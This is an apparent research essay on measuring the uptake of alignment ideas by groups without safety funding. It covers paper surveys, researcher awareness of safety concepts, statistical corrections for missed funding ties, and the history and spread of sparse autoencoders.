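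The compilers also named one leading organization for each linked paper where they could. MATS, a program that pairs junior researchers with mentors in AI safety, came first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The compilers counted a fellowship program as the leading organization even if only the acknowledgments named it. They warn that they credited Mila more readily than companies, including for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. One of Mila's many machine learning researchers could produce a linked paper without ever having held a safety grant.

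The acknowledgments of philanthropic funders are closer to what we need. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. That is at most 138 different papers, or 6% of those with full text. But we can't count all of the other 94% as having no ties to safety funders, because this search would rarely find a group's earlier grants, donated computing time or government grants with a philanthropic partner. The compilers also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with the organizations on their list.

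Some papers without a link come from companies, because a paper written entirely by employees of a company that isn't on the list has no link. Such papers could be common, since many companies publish safety research, broadly defined. ETO, the Georgetown observatory, counts 241 safety articles with an author from IBM between 2019 and 2024, 162 from Tencent and 125 from Alibaba.

The survey also counts papers instead of groups, so the published totals don't show how many groups wrote the 804 unlinked papers in 2026.

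### Safety topics and alignment ideas

The survey also has a more basic problem, which a complete search for funding would not fix. It identifies papers about safety, and these need not use ideas from alignment research. The language model assigned each paper to one of 17 topics. The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers: interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior from a model (286).

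*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) grouped papers by their citations to each other and found eight groups related to safety, with 15,197 papers in total. The largest group on robustness had 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a model fail. For example, a few small stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera system read it as a speed limit sign. The two most cited papers on robustness date from 2014 and 2015, when few researchers had safety funding. A laboratory that continues this work today can publish a safety paper without drawing on alignment research.

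Interpretability also had other sources. In Toner and Acharya's data, the most cited paper on the topic was a 2014 method for visualizing what happens inside networks that classify images. Researchers in the European Union published nearly as much as those in the United States on interpretability, though not on robustness. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have contributed, because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The conference survey has a separate class for explanation, which probably removes some of this work. The remaining 657 papers are still counted together, whether they use sparse autoencoders or any other way of looking inside a model.

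The survey can also miss uptake. If a paper about something else, such as proteins, uses an alignment idea, the language model would probably not put it in the safety class. Reward-model overoptimization and specification gaming don't have their own topics, so the totals don't show how often researchers study either one.

Some topics specific to concerns about advanced AI hardly appear. Nine papers are about control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations and 2 on the welfare of AI systems.

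These numbers don't necessarily mean that other researchers have rejected the ideas. The compilers point out that they left out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Each paper is also counted under only one topic, so some work on control may be among the 53 papers on monitoring. Several of these topics are only a few years old. Still, if conference papers on control stay this rare while papers on interpretability and robustness multiply, the rising share of safety papers will be a poor measure of the uptake of ideas that began in alignment research.

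### Broader and older counts

ETO's counts cover far more papers than the conference survey does. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

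The newest figures, from ETO, cover 2019 to 2024 and include 11,829 articles with an author from an American organization. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The number of articles grew by 1,481% in India and 365% in China, compared with 66% in the United States. Most of the large safety funders are American or British, so the faster growth in India and China could be a sign of independent interest. But ETO's broad definition also covers topics such as human-computer interaction, so researchers in a country can publish thousands of these articles without using any alignment idea. ETO reports countries, organizations and citations, but not who funded the work.

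Revisions to the underlying data can also change these figures a lot. In the earlier data, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. The newer data has about 1,700 fewer such articles, even though it drops 2018 and adds 2024, when far more people were working on AI. The likely causes are more accurate affiliation data and a new classification of research fields, both of which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions. Someone comparing two releases could mistake such a revision for a trend.

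A bibliographic database from 2020 is an early attempt to separate the work of safety organizations from everyone else's. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning future systems powerful enough to reshape society. Its compilers linked a paper to one of 17 organizations if an author listed that organization as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. In 2019, 73 of the 92 technical papers had such a link. In 2020, 50 of 82 did, so the number of papers without a link rose from 19 to 32.

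The apparent growth in outside interest may not be real, because the list of organizations left out Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, though it included DeepMind and OpenAI. A paper by a student with an Open Philanthropy fellowship could therefore count as outside work. The compilers also couldn't explain why the total fell in 2020, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions.

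The compilers found papers mainly by asking the organizations for lists and reading existing reviews, which favored insiders. One researcher objected that the database included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but left out another paper by the same first author from the same year, which had four times as many citations but no DeepMind co-authors. The inclusion rules made this bias worse for measuring uptake, because they excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI, which is true of most independent users of an alignment method.

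A newer collection has the same limitation. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They took 383 of the safety papers from an earlier review and gathered the other 1,397 (78%) from 35 laboratories and individual authors known for safety work. They also left out papers about specific applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids. This was a reasonable way to map the two fields' concerns, but we can't tell from a list of known safety researchers how many other people use their ideas.

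### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labeled each author by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The share would have been roughly half if authors had chosen partners regardless of field.

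The 83.1% figure describes a smaller part of the field than it seems to. Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the 20,690 authors. This excluded newcomers who had tried an idea once, who are among the most important people to count when measuring uptake. Of the remaining authors, 51% had both safety and ethics keywords. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) are consistent with the 83.1% only if the calculation used two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group.

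The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, so a few people also appear to connect the two communities. But most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide, since the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

None of these figures measures funding. A collaboration between a group with a large safety grant and one with none counts as within safety if both work on interpretability. Ethics researchers are also only one of many groups that could take up an alignment idea, and probably not the most likely one. A laboratory that works on translation or robotics has more use for a reward model, but the collection includes its papers only if they contain a safety or ethics keyword.

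Gnewuch and colleagues divided a large set of AI papers into those with industry funding, those with other funding and those with no recorded funder, then calculated what share of each group's references went to industry-funded work. The same calculation with safety funders in place of companies would show how much papers without safety funding cite papers that have it. However, citations don't show whether researchers used the ideas, and safety funders are harder to identify than large companies.

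### What AI researchers know about safety

Surveys can reach people whose papers never mention an idea. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers and engineers how well they knew four safety concepts and four from ordinary machine learning. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics.

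The table shows the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it. It leaves out two basic machine learning concepts that nearly everyone knew.

| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight: ways to supervise systems more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
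| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimization: choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields: a way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

Only 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports this as the share who had heard of it. That share must be higher than 37%, because the 63% in the table includes people who had heard of the concept but knew nothing more.

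The people who replied were probably more familiar with AI safety than the nine in ten who didn't. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that paid for the survey. The results are nearly two years old, and the share of safety papers at the main conferences has doubled since 2024, so more researchers may know these terms now.

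A survey that asks about names will miss some researchers who use or accept an idea without knowing what it is called. Most machine learning models are trained by some form of empirical risk minimization, yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of the term. And 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of those who agreed couldn't have known much about instrumental convergence.

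Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, low uptake of an alignment idea might just mean that few people have come across it. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, which could explain the correlation. Respondents' views hardly changed after they read a short text about AI risk, which gives little support to the idea that information alone would persuade them.

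The survey had no questions about sparse autoencoders, reward-model overoptimization or specification gaming. It also recorded respondents' jobs but not their funding, so an academic with a safety grant counts the same as one without.

Larger surveys have covered different questions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries on what worried them most about AI. The answers can show how many researchers share the concerns behind alignment research, but not how many use its methods, since someone who never thinks about an AI catastrophe may still train models with RLHF. To measure uptake, a survey would have to ask conference authors which methods they had used in the past few years and who had funded their work.

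### Independent checks of alignment papers

Independent tests of an alignment idea are among the most informative kinds of uptake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study that looked for signs of such tests in ten papers: four on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, though nine had a substantial discussion of their limitations.

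None of the ten papers had independent verification, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that do runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie argues that the practice can't be common even at the upper end, but more than one paper in four would be a respectable rate in many fields. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way. If it also finds no verification in 30 papers, the upper limit will fall to about 11%.

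The main problem with using this result to measure uptake is that a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main claim. Other researchers usually have to read the paper before they can test the claim, so their tests appear later, in other papers. A larger sample won't fix this. To find out whether untied groups had checked any of the ten claims, someone would have to search the papers that cite them.

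## Correcting the count and choosing a comparison

If we know how often a search for funding ties goes wrong, we can correct its total without knowing which groups it mislabeled. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a medical test misses some infections and reports others that aren't there. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and it works just as well for funding.

### Correcting for missed ties

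The Rogan–Gladen correction is:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed share is the share of groups (or papers) that the search flagged as tied. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of untied groups that the search left unflagged.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction by adding the shares of all groups that are flagged correctly and falsely. The correctly flagged share is sensitivity × true share, and the falsely flagged share is (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share). Setting the sum equal to the observed share and solving for the true share gives the formula.

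We can test the formula on the earlier example of 100 groups, where 40 had a tie and the search flagged 20 of them plus 5 others. The observed share is 25%, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 55 out of 60, or 91.7%. The formula gives 0.167 ÷ 0.417, or 40%, which matches the true share.

In the conference survey, 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 (15.7%) had a link to a safety organization or funder. A language model checked every match, so false links are probably rare. If there are none, specificity is 100% and the corrected share is the observed share divided by the sensitivity. The table shows the corrected share of linked papers under different assumptions.

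| Share of true links found | No false links | 5% of unlinked papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| 70% | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 31.4% | 23.8% |
| 30% | 52.4% | 42.9% |

The result depends mostly on sensitivity. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which suggests using the first row. But that estimate doesn't cover older grants, donated computing or funders missing from the list, so the third row may be closer to the truth if we want to count every link. Even in that row, 69% of the papers have no link. Assuming the search found no false links, it would have to miss more than two thirds of all links for linked papers to be the majority.

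A search can be this poor. In the social media study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, only about 41% of the papers with a known industry tie contained evidence of one. If the search in the conference survey had the same sensitivity, the linked share would be 38%. This is only a rough guide, because company ties differ from safety funding and the wider search counted past co-authors.

The formula can also show that an assumption doesn't fit the data. In the same study, public records revealed 14% of editors' years of company funding. If the search had that sensitivity, the linked share would be 112%, which is impossible, so its sensitivity must have been higher than 14%.

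Sensitivity is also an estimate, and usually the least precise one. Suppose a coder knows from CVs that 50 papers have a tie, and the search flagged 25 of them, for an estimated sensitivity of 50%. The corrected share is then 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 41%. If we knew that sensitivity was exactly 50%, the interval would be 27% to 36%. Checking more papers by hand would narrow the first interval more than adding papers to the survey would.

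False links distort the count most when real ties are rare. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test detects 94.1% of infections and correctly clears 96.9% of uninfected people, so the corrected share is 2.4%, less than half the observed share. The corrected share has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 uninfected people. A search for a small funder has the same problem, since a few wrong matches to the funder's abbreviation could outnumber its real grants.

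Error rates can also differ between years or types of paper, in which case each year or type needs its own correction. Suppose the conference survey's search found 90% of links in the papers from before 2026 but only 50% in 2026, because new funders had appeared that weren't on the list. The corrected shares would be 38% before 2026 and 31% in 2026, compared with uncorrected shares of about a third and 16%, so most of the fall would disappear. All of it would disappear if sensitivity dropped from 90% to about 42%.

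If nobody has measured the error rate for some type of paper, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. *From Alarms to Probabilities* uses ranges to correct for mistakes by people checking fault alarms from industrial machines. In a blind test of the hardest cases, reviewers wrongly confirmed a fault 58% of the time. The correction therefore assumes a false-positive rate of 15% to 30% for sets of alarms with many hard cases and 5% to 10% for clear alarms. A correction for funding could similarly use one range for papers with full acknowledgments and another for preprints without any.

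### Estimating what two sources both missed

Without a hand-checked list of ties, one can estimate sensitivity by comparing two incomplete sources. Suppose a search of acknowledgments finds 120 tied papers, a search of grant lists finds 80, and 48 papers appear in both. The acknowledgments search therefore finds 48 of the 80 papers from the grant lists, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all tied papers, there are 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 in total. The two searches together find 152, so neither finds the remaining 48.

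Ecologists call this method capture–recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations from marked animals they catch again. Its general form, as *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives it, is:

total = (number in source A × number in source B) ÷ number in both

In the example, the two searches together have a sensitivity of 76% (152 out of 200), which can be used in the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the 152 papers came from a collection of 500, the correction would raise the observed share from 30% to 40%.

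*The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web* (Khabsa and Giles, 2014) used the overlap between two academic search engines in this way. It estimated that at least 114 million scholarly documents in English were available online and that Google Scholar covered nearly 100 million of them.

The estimate becomes unstable when the overlap is small. If the two searches found 12 and 8 papers with 4 in common, the total would be 24, but with 3 in common it would be 32. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version of the formula, used in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, avoids this by adding 1 to all three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result. For the larger example, it gives 199, with a 95% confidence interval from about 172 to 226.

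The more serious problem is that the method assumes the two sources are independent, meaning that a tie's presence in one doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. Funding records probably violate this assumption. A large grant to a well-known professor is likely to be in both the paper and the funder's database, while a small travel grant to a student may be in neither. The overlap then consists mostly of ties that are easy to find, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are, so the estimated total is too low.

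*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* measures this dependence with a cross-product ratio (2014), better known as an odds ratio. It is 1 if the sources are independent. If it is 2, the odds of appearing in the grant lists are twice as high for a tie that the acknowledgments mention as for one they don't. The number that both sources missed is the odds ratio × (found only in A × found only in B) ÷ found in both. In the example, 72 papers were only in the acknowledgments and 32 only in the grant lists:

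| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total tied papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 48 | 200 |
| 2 | 96 | 248 |
| 3 | 144 | 296 |
| 5 | 240 | 392 |

Two sources alone can't reveal the odds ratio, because it depends on the number of papers missing from both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources. CVs could be the third. Suppose they reveal 60 tied papers. Acknowledgments mention the tie in 30 of these, and the grant lists include 18 of those 30 and 9 of the other 30. The odds ratio is (18 × 21) ÷ (12 × 9), or 3.5. If the odds ratio is the same for papers whose ties aren't on a CV, 168 papers are missing from both the acknowledgments and the grant lists instead of 48, and the total is 320.

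If no third source is available, it is best to report the total for several odds ratios, as in the table. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) includes a similar analysis, in which slight dependence had little effect on the estimate but stronger dependence mattered.

Closely related sources should count as one. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two sets of official death records for this reason before comparing them with church records. Likewise, a grants database that copies its entries from funders' websites should be counted with those websites as a single source.

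Some errors raise the estimate instead. If spelling differences hide 5 of the 48 matches, it rises from 200 to 223. False ties also inflate it because they rarely appear in both sources, so it is best to remove them first. The two searches must also cover the same papers and years. No calculation can recover ties that neither source could contain, such as unannounced private gifts.

### Counts and shares

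A corrected count can still mislead if the literature is growing quickly. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. If the monthly number of papers on an idea doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, it only kept pace with arXiv as a whole.

Even a comparison with all submissions overstates the uptake of an idea in AI, because submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026). If the number of papers using an idea tripled in that time, their share of all submissions rose by about half, but their number relative to the AI category fell by at least half.

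Part of this growth comes from the same people writing more papers. Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author, and Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is seeing more "salami papers", where researchers split one study into several articles. Counting groups instead of papers largely corrects for this, as long as the comparison also counts groups.

Changes to arXiv's rules make comparisons over several years harder. Since October 1, 2026, each researcher can submit only two papers a month. About a year earlier, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. Reviews mention many ideas without using them, so the earlier change probably reduced passing mentions more than use.

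The most useful comparison is with the groups that could realistically have used the idea, which for sparse autoencoders excludes a laboratory that proves theorems about sorting algorithms. Suppose 20 of the 400 untied groups studying language models used sparse autoencoders in 2023, and 90 of 1,500 did in 2025. The number of groups using the method grew 4.5-fold, but their share rose only from 5% to 6%.

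The same applies to countries. ETO found that Chinese organizations may be less prominent in AI safety than in other areas of AI, so a rapid rise in Chinese safety papers may partly reflect how much AI research China produces.

### Choosing a comparison idea

Interest in language models has increased the use of many methods at once, so a rising share still doesn't show that an idea spread because of anything particular to it. Comparing the idea with a similar one from outside alignment research removes some of this effect.

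An alignment idea and its comparison should solve similar problems, take similar effort to try and have appeared at about the same time. For sparse autoencoders, one candidate is the linear probe, a simple classifier that checks whether a model's internal activity contains a certain piece of information. For specification gaming, the comparison could be shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to predict the right answer, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. Neither match is perfect. Linear probes, for example, are older and take much less effort to try, so it makes sense to compare them with sparse autoencoders the same number of years after each appeared, as well as in the same calendar year.

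The comparison idea needs a funding search too. If safety funders paid for much of the work on it, the comparison will understate the effect of their funding on the alignment idea's uptake. The choice of comparison should come before the counting, because once the counts are in, it is easy to find some method that grew more slowly than the alignment idea.

Suppose the number of untied groups using an alignment idea rises from 10 to 60 in two years, while the number using the comparison idea rises from 40 to 160. The first grew sixfold and the second fourfold, a ratio of 1.5. But with so few groups, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.2, so the alignment idea may have grown more slowly. Using several comparison ideas makes the result less dependent on the peculiarities of any one.

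Ideas that companies use in their products should be compared with each other. RLHF improves chatbots, so a fair comparison is another popular training method, such as low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a large model with less compute by training a small number of extra weights. Comparing RLHF with linear probes would mostly measure the demand for better chatbots.

Alignment ideas with little commercial use should be counted separately from the rest. If groups without safety funding take up RLHF but ignore work on controlling an AI system that is trying to do harm, a combined total would make interest in alignment look broad when most of the interest was in products. An idea's commercial use can also change, so the coder should record when companies began to use it. For RLHF, the years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 should be analyzed separately from the years after it.

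### The Citation Preference Ratio

Another comparison takes the amount of funded research into account. Gnewuch and Ruas introduced the Citation Preference Ratio, which shows whether papers with a certain kind of funding receive more citations than their number would predict:

ratio = citations to papers with that funding ÷ expected citations

expected citations = all citations × (papers with that funding ÷ all papers)

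A ratio of 1 means that these papers receive citations in proportion to their number. A ratio above 1 means they receive more.

The ratio for company-funded AI papers rose between 2018 and 2022, and was above 1 by 2021. The ratio for papers with no recorded funder fell from 2019 onward, but stayed above the ratio for company-funded papers until 2022. Papers with other funding, mostly public, had a low but rising ratio. Company-funded papers gained citations even as their share of conference papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

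Researchers without company money contributed to this rise. Between 2018 and 2022, the average share of references that went to company-funded work grew by 44% in papers with other funding, 39% in papers with no recorded funder, and 41% in company-funded papers.

The ratio is sensitive to which papers and citations it includes. Gnewuch and Ruas also report average citations for each kind of paper, which imply a ratio of about 2.3 for company-funded papers but only 0.4 for those with no recorded funder. These figures are hard to reconcile with the yearly ratios, which were higher for papers with no recorded funder until 2022. The two calculations probably cover different sets of papers or citations, so anyone who reports such a ratio should publish the underlying counts.

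To apply the ratio to alignment, we can replace company funding with safety funding and count only citations from untied groups. Suppose a collection has 1,000 papers on an idea, of which 260 (26%) have safety funding. Untied groups cite papers in the collection 500 times, and 200 of those citations go to safety-funded papers. The expected number is 26% of 500, or 130, so the ratio is 200 ÷ 130, or 1.54.

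The papers' ages may explain some of that excess. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, papers received the most citations two years after publication. If safety-funded papers make up 34% of the older papers in the collection but only 16% of the newest (shares close to those in the conference survey), and nearly all the citations go to older papers, then the proper comparison is with 34%, and the ratio is only 1.18. Calculating expected citations separately for each publication year avoids this problem.

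If the search misses half of the safety-funded papers at random, their measured shares of papers and citations both halve, and the ratio stays at 1.54. But the ratio can be badly wrong if the search mislabels the citing groups. Suppose half of the 500 citations come from groups with undiscovered safety funding, and 54% of these citations go to safety-funded papers. If the truly untied groups have no preference, 26% of their citations go to such papers, and the overall share is still the same 40%.

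A high ratio therefore doesn't prove independent interest, even when every label is right. Untied groups might cite safety-funded papers because they use the ideas, because everyone in the field cites the same few famous papers, or because they use a tool that a paper introduced. Gnewuch and Ruas mention the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's widely used machine learning software, as one reason company-funded work receives so many citations. And if untied groups do use the ideas, a high ratio could mean they still rely on funded groups for new results.

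A low ratio is just as ambiguous. Untied groups may have rejected the idea, learned it from a textbook, or developed it so far that they mostly cite each other. Some preference for citing one's own kind is also normal. Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers with each of three types of funding cited that type more than other papers did. The difference was smallest for company-funded papers, at about two percentage points.

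Counting only citations that show use would make the ratio more informative. If 150 of the 200 citations to safety-funded papers and 100 of the 300 to other papers were passing mentions, 250 citations would remain. Only 50 of those (20%) would be to safety-funded papers, and the ratio would fall from 1.54 to 0.77.

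## The spread of sparse autoencoders

Between 2023 and 2026, sparse autoencoders spread from a few papers on small language models to research on proteins, brain recordings, news headlines and film recommendations. To judge how much of this spread counts as uptake of an alignment idea, we need to know what the method computes and which part of it came from alignment researchers.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

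The input is a list of numbers, x, that describes a network's internal activity at one moment, for example while a language model processes one word. An encoder turns x into a longer list, z, whose entries are the features. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. The basic version, which Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, apply to recommendations, is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

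x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of offsets. The autoencoder learns all four in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature's direction is a column of D. The rebuilt activity, x̂, is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is, plus b.

Training minimizes this loss, added up over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

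The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations, where λ is a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps only the k most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

The list of features is usually much longer than x. The autoencoder in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* turns 320 numbers into 10,240 features, and the one in *MotifAE* turns 1,280 into 40,960, a 32-fold increase in both cases. Autoencoders use so many features because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*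 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one number, as the first minus the second. A value of 3 means that the first feature is active, and −2 means that the second is. This fails only when both are active at once, which seldom happens if each feature is rare. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU comes closer to recovering both perfectly, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

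The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x is (1, 1) for a text on algebra, and the autoencoder has learned three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for mathematics, (0, 1) for equations and (0.71, 0.71) for algebra. It can rebuild x from mathematics and equations, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it can use algebra alone, with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The second penalty is smaller, so the mathematics feature stays off even though the text is about mathematics. Researchers call this feature absorption. This is one reason a feature that looks easy to interpret may miss many of the texts it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) set out to measure that problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

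### Who contributed what

The core idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild natural images from a few active elements at a time, and the elements came to resemble the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Machine learning researchers used sparse autoencoders well before anyone applied them to chatbots. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) trace the L1 penalty in the loss above to a 2011 paper by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, and TopK to a 2014 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. These early autoencoders worked directly on images and learned features such as edges.

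Researchers had also applied sparse methods to language before 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study of sparse, interpretable sentence representations as a precedent. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, broke down the internal activity of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They used dictionary learning, a method closely related to sparse autoencoders.

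Alignment researchers did not invent the autoencoder or the idea of looking for sparse features in a language model. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* credits three works with the current approach: an interim report on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research) and two papers from 2023, one by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and one by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Both teams trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found features that could be described briefly, such as "Arabic text". In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the method also worked on much larger models. Anthropic also released a chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer because its developers had amplified one feature.

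Alignment researchers added a way of using the method. They treated superposition as the reason single neurons are hard to interpret, trained very wide autoencoders on a model's activity to undo it, labeled the resulting features based on the inputs that activate them, and changed the model's behavior by turning features up or down. They also supplied the evidence that made other people want to try this approach.

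A suitable count would include papers in which researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to another trained network's internal activity or output representations to find features that people can interpret or adjust. This excludes autoencoders applied directly to photographs. It includes work by biologists who have never thought about alignment, although, as with RLHF, they have adopted the technique and not the concerns behind it.

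Researchers in other fields who use sparse autoencoders credit different sources for the method. The economics paper *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) attributes it to Bricken and colleagues. *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) credits Ng's 2011 lecture notes, and cites the Anthropic and OpenAI papers for the discovery that the features are interpretable. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) presents sparse autoencoders as part of the long history of sparse coding in statistics.

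### Use in other fields

Biologists were among the first outside users, because they already had language models trained on proteins, genes and cells. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM found thousands of interpretable features in a protein model, including some that correspond to binding sites. The study of nanobodies (small antibody fragments) copied its autoencoder from Simon and Zou, so the method reached it through another biology paper. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, a genomics study, trained autoencoders on a layer of a DNA model that the interpretability company Goodfire had used before, so companies can evidently help spread the method too.

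In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied the method to two models of single cells, Geneformer and scGPT, and published more than 107,000 features. Between 29% and 59% of the features, depending on the layer, matched entries in databases of known biology, such as lists of genes that work together. But the features contained little information about which genes control which others.

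Other groups have applied the method to recordings of the heart and brain. *CADENCE* presents itself as the first known application to a model of physiological signals over time. But *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), from the same month, mentions earlier work on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. Coders should therefore not rely on such claims to date a method's arrival in a field.

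In social science, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find what distinguishes, for example, headlines that get many clicks. A language model first converted each text into a list of numbers, which the autoencoder turned into features. A regression then picked the features that best predicted clicks. Another language model compared texts that activated a feature strongly with texts that activated it weakly, and described the difference. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks, and the researchers tested it on texts they had held back.

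Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with 24 for the best competing method. The researchers also tested versions without a sparse autoencoder, and the best of these produced 30 significant hypotheses. The rest of the procedure stayed nearly the same, which is good evidence that the autoencoder itself helped.

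Other researchers have since used their method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends it so that researchers can account for other variables. Slides for economists from the NBER, an American economics research organization, cite the original method only in passing, as one of several tools for generating hypotheses.

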